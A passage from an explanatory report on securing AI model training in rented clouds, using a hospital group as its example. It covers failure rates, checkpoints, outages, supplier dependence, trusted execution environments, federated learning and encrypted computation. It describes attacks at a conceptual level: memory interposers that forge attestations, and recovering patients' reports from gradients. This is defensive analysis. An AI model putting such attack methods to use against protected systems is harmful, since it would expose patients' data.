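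Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. A thief who resells model access runs up a bill, and one who wants to sell stolen files usually advertises them. Poisoned training data produces no bill, and the resulting model can pass all its ordinary tests. None of the cases in the table involves poisoned training data, which might suggest that criminals don't bother with it. But suppose that ten such attacks had happened and that victims notice each one with a probability of 5%. The chance that nobody would have noticed any of them is

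0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, though it is evidence against poisoning being both common and easy to spot.

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many projects ran without trouble, and there is no public register of them. Even for a single breach, the figures are incomplete. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers but says only that a "limited number" of accounts were affected, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its customers lost anything.

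## What happens when the cloud fails or service is withdrawn?

Losing a service is much easier to notice than losing data. If the hospital group's rented machines stop halfway through a training run, the group will know within minutes. How much it loses depends on what it saved, where it stored the copy and whether another provider can rent it suitable machines.

### Why one broken part can stop a large job

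The hospital group's job fits on one server, but the largest models need tens of thousands of GPUs working on the same training step. Each GPU handles part of the work, then they all exchange results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, if one GPU or server fails, every machine normally has to go back to the last checkpoint and set up its network connections again.

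With enough parts, rare failures become routine. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, in which each network link lasts five years on average:

5 years ÷ 100,000 = 43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 ≈ 26 minutes

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

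Servers seem to have become more reliable since then. On a later job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if each of its servers held eight GPUs.

| Training job | GPUs | Time between failures | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | About 3 hours | Over 90% |
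| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, usual method | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, new method | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made training progress for up to 97% of the total time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or the 44% in the third row. That figure is optimistic because it leaves out the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. Meta's new method divides the machines into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so the other groups can keep training while the one with the fault restarts. This barely affected the quality of the finished model in tests, but those tests used only 256 GPUs.

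A failure every 18 minutes is also more frequent than cluster size alone would explain. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs should fail about every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate of 30 minutes. A cluster this large has to span several buildings, and the network between them may cause additional failures.

Hardware failure is a much smaller risk for the hospital group. At the same rate, a single server would fail about once every 435 days, so a three-day job has less than a 1% chance of being interrupted.

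### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving takes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let S be the time it takes to save, M the average time between failures and T the training time between one save and the next. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so it wastes about T/2. The share of time lost is therefore roughly

S/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as T grows and the second one rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard approximation for the best interval:

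T = √(2 × S × M)

If a save takes 2 minutes and a failure happens every 3 hours,

T = √(2 × 2 × 180) = √720 ≈ 27 minutes

| Training time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 3% | 23% |
| 27 minutes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 3% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 33% | 35% |

An interval somewhat off the best one does little harm. Restarting adds a loss that doesn't depend on the interval. For example, a 10-minute restart every 3 hours loses about 6% of the time.

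Even at the best interval, 2-minute saves would lose more time than Meta lost on Llama 3. To lose less than 10% of training time with a failure every 3 hours, each save must delay training by less than about 54 seconds. That is difficult with a large model because, as *FFTrainer* (2025) explains, the files are very big and the storage network often has less capacity than the training network.

The formula assumes that somebody notices a failure straight away. Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), this caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues say that tracing such faults took several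 hours to several days. Every checkpoint saved in the meantime may contain the damage, so a developer needs to keep some older ones.

An adapter's checkpoint is small enough to save in about a second. The formula gives an interval of about two and a half hours between saves for the hospital group, but saving every ten minutes would take less than 0.2% of training time and also protect the group from its own mistakes.

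### Outages and damaged buildings

Frequent checkpoints don't help during a power failure if they are stored in the same building as the machines. One of Google's London data centres lost power in October 2026 when an underground cable failed. A misconfigured controller in the power system worsened the outage, and the disruption lasted about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists hospitals, courts and banks among those affected. The building was one of the region's three "availability zones", which providers keep separate so that one can fail without the others. A customer with a copy of its checkpoint in another zone could probably have resumed training there, if it could find free GPUs.

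In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS confirmed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. More drone activity disrupted its sites in the region weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. Because several sites in the same region were in danger at once, a backup copy in another zone of that region would have offered much less protection than one in another country. However, a hospital group may not be allowed to send patient records abroad, and should check this before an outage.

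The effects on AI training are poorly documented. Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by a Microsoft outage in November 2026, which lasted more than 24 hours. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and a hidden software bug. But the services he lists are mostly office programs such as Outlook and Teams, so the outage may have stopped the companies' email without affecting their training jobs.

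Specialised AI clouds have had trouble with cooling. On November 20, CoreWeave switched off some machines at one site to reduce heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), a page that collects providers' status reports. Six days later, outages.live recorded that liquid-cooled GPU servers in one hall at the same site might be unavailable. Neither entry describes what happened to customers' jobs, and companies have little reason to announce that they lost a day of training.

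### What makes it hard to leave

A customer whose provider keeps failing can move elsewhere, but moving is difficult, partly because some providers design their own chips. Google rents out its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and code written to run fast on one kind of chip often needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Anthropic uses both, along with chips from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told investors its software for spreading work across these chips took "years of significant investment to build".

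Many providers also charge for data that leaves their network. At a plausible price of 9 cents per gigabyte, moving 10 gigabytes of text reports and adapters would cost the hospital group 90 cents. If it later trained on the scans, moving 100 terabytes would cost $9,000 and take more than nine days at 1 gigabit per second. European law gives customers some rights to switch, but those rights don't guarantee that the new provider will have machines available.

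A managed tuning service can be harder to leave. If the service doesn't let the hospital group download its adapter, the group can take its reports and labels elsewhere but has to train again. The group should check whether it can download the adapter before it uploads anything. It would avoid most of these problems by using an open-weight starting model, common Nvidia chips and its own training code.

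Scarce capacity is harder to avoid. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company said in its filing that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term deals, and gave this as the main reason for its operating loss. A customer that has to leave a provider quickly would be buying in the same market.

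### How much Anthropic depends on a few suppliers

Anthropic disclosed these arrangements because it plans to sell shares to the public. In its amended filing of November 2, it reported total commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The table shows the terms with four large suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) is the source for everything except the amount for Google, which comes from the amended filing as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

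| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, but it can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
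| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to the first three even if it uses less. Those companies also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. Neither would be a security breach in the usual sense. A supplier could slow down a rival by giving its own models the newest chips first, without touching the rival's data.

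SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, can end its agreements. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same machines at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX will lose revenue if computing becomes plentiful and cheap, as IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports.

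The sums involved make Palihapitiya's scenario serious. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Double that would be $6.2 billion, more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was about $5.7 billion. Musk also wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the agreement's short term, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), so SpaceX presumably valued the right to leave.

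But SpaceX would be taking a risk too. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX can credibly threaten to leave only if other buyers are waiting for that much capacity.

Anthropic is building up dedicated, partner-run data centres to depend less on its competitors, but this brings other uncertainties. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a partner finding the money to build, and the company warns that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Cape Fear Advisors calculate that nearly all of that sum falls due after September 2027, several months after SpaceX can first give notice.

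### When a provider suspends a customer

The hospital group is too small to negotiate terms like these. It would accept a provider's standard contract, which usually allows the provider to suspend an account over unpaid bills, suspected abuse or a security risk, sometimes without notice. A thief who misuses the group's access key could therefore cause the provider to suspend the group's account.

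A provider may also suspend a customer for legal reasons. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A few days is a short interruption for most training projects, but a hospital that used its model every day would need another way to sort urgent reports until service returned.

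Suspending a cloud account affects every copy stored under it, in any zone or country, whereas a power failure affects a building. An accident can do the same. In May 2024, Google mistakenly deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the duplicate that UniSuper kept in a second location. Backups with another provider helped the fund to recover, but its members lacked normal access to their accounts for more than a week.

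### Is a second cloud worth the risk?

UniSuper's experience is a good argument for using two providers, but every extra copy is also something to guard. Suppose that each provider is down for 0.1% of the time, and that each has a 2% chance per year of letting an intruder reach the hospital group's data. If the two are independent,

chance that both are down at once = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001%

chance that at least one leaks in a year = 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

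The second provider cuts the expected downtime from almost nine hours a year to about half a minute, but it nearly doubles the risk of a leak. The actual reduction in downtime is smaller because switching takes time and the two providers may not be independent. Both might rent space in the same data centre, or the group might use the same password for both.

The hospital group can get most of the benefit without the extra risk by using the second cloud only for storage. It can encrypt its reports, labels, code and latest checkpoints before uploading them, and keep the key outside both clouds. The second provider can't read these files because a backup, unlike a training job, doesn't need to be decrypted on the provider's machines. If the first provider fails, the group can decide whether to decrypt the data and resume training in the second cloud. It should test this recovery once in advance,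 since a missing key or file could make the backup unusable.

A company that serves customers from several clouds at once can't do this, because the machines in each cloud need usable weights. RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and each new cloud makes that harder. Splitting one training job between clouds wouldn't help much either. Salpekar and colleagues measured delays 30 times as long between GPUs in neighbouring buildings as between GPUs in the same rack, and two providers' sites may be much further apart.

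### When a data owner withdraws its data

A second cloud doesn't help if the data owner withdraws. A partner hospital that supplies a fifth of the reports for a shared model might withdraw eight hours into a ten-hour training run, perhaps because of a complaint from patients, a change of management or a better offer.

If the partner only wants to stop further use of its reports, the developer can drop them and continue. If the partner also wants their influence removed from the model, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the first of them was used, as with a patient's deletion request. Because all the reports are shuffled together, going back loses the full eight hours.

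The developer can prepare for the partner withdrawing by training on the partner's reports last and keeping a checkpoint from before that stage. The finished model may be skewed towards the partner's patients, because their reports were the most recent training data. Training a separate adapter for each hospital makes withdrawal even easier, but a hospital with few reports would no longer benefit from the others' examples.

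The later a partner can withdraw, the more it can demand for staying, much as SpaceX could with scarce machines. The two hospitals should therefore agree before training starts on how much notice either must give, who pays for retraining, and whether withdrawal covers checkpoints and finished weights as well as the reports. The agreement must also cover the encrypted backups, or the partner's reports will remain in the second cloud after everyone believes they have been deleted.

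## Can a data owner train on a cloud it does not trust?

A training job, unlike an encrypted backup, normally exposes the reports and weights to whoever controls the machine. The hospital group has four main ways to avoid this. It can rent a machine whose processor blocks the provider's access, keep the reports on its own machines and send only model updates, have the provider compute on encrypted data, or train part of the model in-house and share only that part.

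None of these prevents the finished model from memorising reports, so the group may still need differential privacy.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory with keys that stay inside the processor. Intel's SGX, an older design, protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor can still pause or delete the virtual machine, but any memory it copies is encrypted.

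A dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was a protected one. Attestation should expose this before any report becomes readable. In outline, it works like this:

1. The hospital group builds a machine image containing its training program and calculates the image's measurement, a hash of the software.
2. It encrypts the reports, uploads them and keeps the data key on a small server of its own.
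3. The provider starts the image. Trusted firmware measures what the machine is really loading and stores the result where the hypervisor can't change it.
4. The group's server sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and asks the processor for a report containing the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the public key.
5. The processor signs this report with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The GPU signs a report about its own state.
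6. The group's server checks the signatures, the measurement, the random number and the firmware versions, and makes sure that debugging is off.
7. If everything matches, the server encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. In principle, only that virtual machine can now decrypt the reports and train on them.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. When the run ends, the virtual machine encrypts the adapter before writing it to the provider's storage.

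The group now has to trust the chip makers instead of the provider's administrators. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), TDX depends on Intel's firmware and hardware supply chain, and SEV-SNP on AMD's security processor and its system for distributing keys. The group must also make sure its own software is secure, because the measurement would still match if the training program wrote patients' reports to an unprotected log.

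This hardware can protect integrity as well as confidentiality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. The group could use such a certificate, instead of repeating the training, to check that the provider ran the agreed training code.

The last step can go wrong even if the attestation is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol checks which software is running but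 not where the machine is. The flaw affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

The processor's protection doesn't cover the GPU. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how Nvidia extends it in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. The GPU's driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, which shares a secret key with the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other and add a tag that reveals any tampering. The design treats the GPU's memory as safe because it is in the same package as the chip.

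If the job uses several GPUs, they must also encrypt the gradients they exchange, because the links between them run outside the packages. This can slow training a great deal. Lee and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which each GPU trains a full copy of the model on different examples, and the GPUs pass their gradients around a ring to add them up. With n GPUs and k such exchanges in each training step, every GPU carries out

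4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption or decryption operations, each with its own tamper check. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, k was 142, so with four GPUs each one needed 1,704 operations per step.

Nvidia had not released the drivers for this arrangement, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later measured Nvidia's own version on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

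| Study | Model | GPUs | Training time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six models | 4 | 8.7 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 4 | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, gradients sent in larger batches | 4 | 3.0 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 1.24 times |
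| Asad and Grunseid | About 43 billion parameters, only some used for each token | 8 | 1.11 times |

The newer hardware probably explains much of the difference, although the two teams also divided the work between GPUs differently. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, so each GPU did very little computation relative to the amount of encryption. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure. They also measured only speed and assumed that the security worked.

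Neither study measured a job spread over several servers. Nvidia's protected mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data takes a slower route through the main processor. A laboratory training across thousands of servers could therefore lose much more than 13%.

The hospital group should lose less. Its starting model takes up 16 GB, and the training state for a 42-million-parameter adapter is only about 0.7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The job should fit on one 80 GB GPU, so it would have no gradients to send between GPUs. The main remaining cost is a delay whenever the processor gives the GPU a command, which Asad and Grunseid put at about 12 microseconds. If a training step took 2 seconds and needed 5,000 commands, the delays would add

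5,000 × 0.000012 = 0.06 seconds, or 3%

### Attacks on the memory

Anyone who can open the server can also attack the connection between its processor and memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. An attacker can use it to observe or interfere with the encrypted data, but not to break the encryption.

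*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Server processors also can't detect when memory returns an old value, because the old value still decrypts correctly.

WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4 memory, which older servers use. WireTap watches the memory, while Battering RAM redirects some of the processor's reads and writes. The interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) watches newer DDR5 memory in the same way. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further on DDR5 by making chosen writes to memory disappear, so that the processor keeps using old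 data.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to memory protected by SGX or SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, signing keys from SEV-SNP machines |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged TDX attestation and, in TDX's default mode, a protected machine's memory |

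Attackers who can forge attestations don't need to touch the server the hospital group uses. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A rogue machine with a stolen attestation key could pass the hospital group's checks, receive the data key and decrypt the group's reports.

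Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their protections. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was not designed to stop attackers with physical access, and that it would not list the attacks in the public register of security flaws. It recommended a stricter integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but that mode doesn't stop DDRop from forging an attestation. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated its position (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD announced that it planned no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

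The companies' replies are consistent with their earlier technical documents, which stated these limits. But many customers choose this hardware because they don't want to trust the operator, who controls physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues write that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud."

A software update can't fix the weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on each write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Server versions dropped this feature so that they could protect up to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

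TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system, but installing the device and completing the attack takes only about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A burglar or a cleaner is unlikely to control the operating system, but a cloud provider already does, and a technician working with a corrupt administrator might. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

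Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre or accept only listed processors. These checks would stop an outsider who had extracted a key from a server at home and make diverted connections harder to exploit. They can't protect the hospital group from its own provider, whose data centre would be on the list.

### Attacks that need only software

An intruder who has taken over a provider's hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer. Sealed hardware should therefore be most useful against remote attacks, but researchers have found ways around it in this case too.

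XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can prevent SEV-SNP from setting up important memory protections. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected AMD machines through traces left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

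Intel's design has had similar trouble. The paper *TDXRay* found that a malicious host could infer confidential data by watching how a protected machine used memory and the cache. Intel's reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), says customers can prevent this by following its guidelines for secure software, which aim to stop secret data from affecting which memory locations a program reads. That is realistic for a short encryption routine but harder for language software, which looks up each word at a different location in a table.

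Chip makers can fix many software flaws with updates, but customers have to install them. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were not yet available. The hospital group's key server should refuse any machine with outdated firmware. It should also refuse all EPYC Milan processors, because someone with the root secret could probably forge the firmware version as well.

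### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays with its owners. Suppose the hospital group and two partner hospitals want to train one model together. A coordinator in the cloud sends all three the current weights w. Each hospital trains briefly on its own reports and returns an update, d, the amount by which its weights have changed. The coordinator then calculates

w′ = w + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3

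and begins the next round. Hospitals with more reports would normally count for more in the average. The coordinator never receives a report, but each hospital needs a machine that can train the model.

The updates can reveal the reports, however. Take a unit that computes w·x + b, where x lists how often four words occur in a report. If e measures how the error responds to the unit's output, the gradient is e·x for the weights and e for b. Suppose a hospital trains on a single report and its update reveals these gradients:

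gradient for the weights = (−1.5, −0.5, 0, −1)

gradient for b = −0.5

Dividing the first by the second gives (3, 1, 0, 2), the exact number of times each word occurred. Feng and Tramèr used the same division with their doctored starting models, but here the coordinator doesn't need to doctor the weights because it sees every update.

Training on many reports at once mixes their gradients, which makes it harder but not impossible to recover the text from them. DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024), an attack on language models, recovered text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 examples.

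Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the total. In the example below, each update is a single number and the arithmetic wraps around from 99 to 0. Hospitals A and B share the mask 62, A and C share 35, and B and C share 81.

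| Hospital | True update | Calculation | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 62 + 35 = 101 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 62 + 81 = 26 | 26 |
| C | 5 | 5 − 35 − 81 = −111 | 89 |
| Total | 16 | 1 + 26 + 89 = 116 | 16 |

The coordinator sees 1, 26 and 89, which look random, but their total is correct. A real system does this for every number in the update, using a much larger range. If one hospital loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. Practical systems therefore give the participants pieces of one another's secrets, so those still connected can reconstruct the missing masks.

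With only three hospitals, A and B can work out C's update by sharing their own and subtracting both from the total (16 − 4 − 7 = 5). A dishonest coordinator could learn a real hospital's update the same way by inventing the other two participants, so the hospitals should verify one another's identities directly. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to notice a poisoned one.

With an adapter, each hospital in federated learning sends 84 MB per round instead of 16 GB. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) says that few developers have used federated learning for language models because synchronising the participants adds a lot of overhead and the results are worse. The method can still work for models of a useful size. Photon, a federated training system presented in 2024, has trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and its developers reported better predictions than with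 ordinary centralised training.

### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on numbers it cannot read. Given the encrypted numbers E(a) and E(b), it can produce E(a + b) or E(a × b) without the key. Only the hospital group can decrypt the result. The group has to trust the encryption scheme and its own handling of the key, but not the provider's staff, the chip makers or anyone who can open the server. But encryption alone doesn't show that the provider did the right calculation.

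Training on encrypted data takes a lot of computation. Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted number, and after several of them the program has to run a slow refresh to keep the noise from hiding the answer. Training a neural network involves very long chains of multiplications, as well as functions that the program can only approximate with additions and multiplications.

HETAL, a system that Lee and colleagues presented in 2023, limits how much of the training is done on encrypted data. The data owner runs an existing model on its own machine to turn each example into a list of numbers, then encrypts those lists. The provider trains only a final layer that sorts the encrypted lists into categories. Training this layer took between 9 and 58 minutes on five standard datasets.

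The hospital group could use HETAL for its urgent-or-routine model but would gain little from it. If the starting model represents each report as 4,096 numbers, a final layer for two labels has only 8,194 weights. A machine that can run the starting model could train that layer in seconds or minutes. The group would need outside help to train the adapter, which is about 5,000 times larger and changes layers throughout the model.

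Multi-party computation divides the data among several computers instead. For example, to share the number 7 among three clouds, the group could send them 48, 95 and 64. These add up to 207, which becomes 7 if the count restarts at 0 after 99. Any two of these numbers reveal nothing about the third. Each cloud can add shared numbers on its own, but the clouds usually have to exchange messages for every multiplication, so the network becomes a bottleneck. The group must also trust the clouds not to combine their shares, though some methods keep the data safe even if more of the clouds conspire.

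Watson, Wagh and Popa reported in 2022 that their system Piranha could train a VGG image classifier this way in a little over a day. An ordinary GPU can train a comparable classifier on small images in well under an hour. An 8-billion-parameter language model is far larger, so neither kind of encrypted training is practical for the hospital group's adapter.

### Separately trained parts

FlexOlmo lets each data owner train its own part of a language model. Shi and colleagues start with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each owner copies some of the model's layers, trains the copies on private data and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because all the owners train alongside the same frozen public model, their trained copies work together later, although no owner has seen another's data.

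The combined model needs a way to choose between modules. Each owner therefore also trains a list of numbers rᵢ that describes the text its module is good at. For each token, with internal representation x, the model calculates

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

and uses the modules with the highest scores. The adjustment bᵢ is negative and stops a module from winning too easily, since it has only ever competed with the public one.

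If an owner withdraws, whoever runs the model deletes that owner's module and list of numbers. No other module was trained on the data, so nothing needs retraining. If a partner hospital pulled out, the hospital group would lose the partner's expertise but none of its own work. Deleting the module helps only if everyone who has a copy does so.

Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven modules, each trained on data such as news, code or academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion for each token. Its average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4. They describe the improvement as 41%, but these averages give 24%. Much of the improvement came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and programming, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

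Keeping the data apart reduced quality. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, that model could train on only half the data and scored 46.3.

A module can also leak the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave several models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they continued with nearly the same text as the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with its mathematics module. The rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data. The hospital group's partners would receive its module and could try to extract data from it directly, so 1.6% is the safer estimate, at which they could recover 160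 of 10,000 reports. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

The owners also need hardware for training. Training the public model on 1 trillion tokens took three days on 512 GPUs. At that speed, training each module on its 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, or nearly ten days on an eight-GPU server. An owner without such a server would have to rent one and again decide whether to trust the provider.

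### A choice for the hospital group

The table compares the costs and the largest examples described above.

| Method | Whom the data owner still has to trust | Main cost | Largest training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Chip makers and anyone able to tamper with the server | 11% to 24% more time on eight GPUs | About 43 billion parameters |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Other participants not to conspire | A training machine for every owner | 7 billion parameters |
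| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption scheme | Up to an hour for one layer | Final layer of a classifier |
| Multi-party computation | Computing parties not to combine their shares | Over a day for a small image classifier | VGG image classifier |
| Separately trained parts | Everyone who receives a module | About 1,800 GPU-hours per owner | 37 billion parameters in total |

If the hospital group trains alone, it should rent a protected virtual machine with one GPU. This slows training only slightly and makes it much harder for an intruder or a careless administrator at the provider to read the reports. The group should keep the data key on its own server, accept only listed processors with current firmware, and still remove patients' names. It should choose a provider it already considers honest, because the hardware offers much less protection against one determined to read the reports.

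A court order is harder to guard against. A provider that receives one can truthfully reply that it doesn't have the key, but a government willing to force it to physically tamper with the hardware might still get the reports. If the group considers that a serious risk, it should buy a machine with one suitable GPU and train in its own building, though it would then have to patch and guard that machine itself.

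If the two partner hospitals join, federated learning with an adapter and secure aggregation would suit them, as long as each has a machine it trusts. Each hospital could rent a protected virtual machine for its share of the training. But if one of them is likely to leave, separate modules would be better, because the others could remove its contribution without repeating their training.

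## Who is responsible for which part of the security?

Whichever method the hospital group chooses, someone has to keep the firmware current, guard the data key and decide who may open each file. Cloud providers divide such tasks between themselves and their customers under the shared responsibility model. AWS's *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes the provider's responsibility for the infrastructure as security "of" the cloud and the customer's responsibility as security "in" the cloud. How much customers have to do depends on the service they use.

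### From rented machines to finished services

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that uses it, and people's use of the application. Generally, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security.

On a rented machine, the provider looks after the building, the hardware and the hypervisor. The hospital group has to update the operating system, check the training code, set the network rules and protect the reports and weights. In a managed tuning service, the provider takes over the operating system and the training code, but the group still chooses the starting model, checks the labels, grants permissions and tests the result. With a finished service, such as an office assistant, the provider does nearly everything, but according to a Microsoft booklet, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures any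 data they provide or generate.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished services and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft sells those services, but the advice is still sensible for a hospital with a small technical team.

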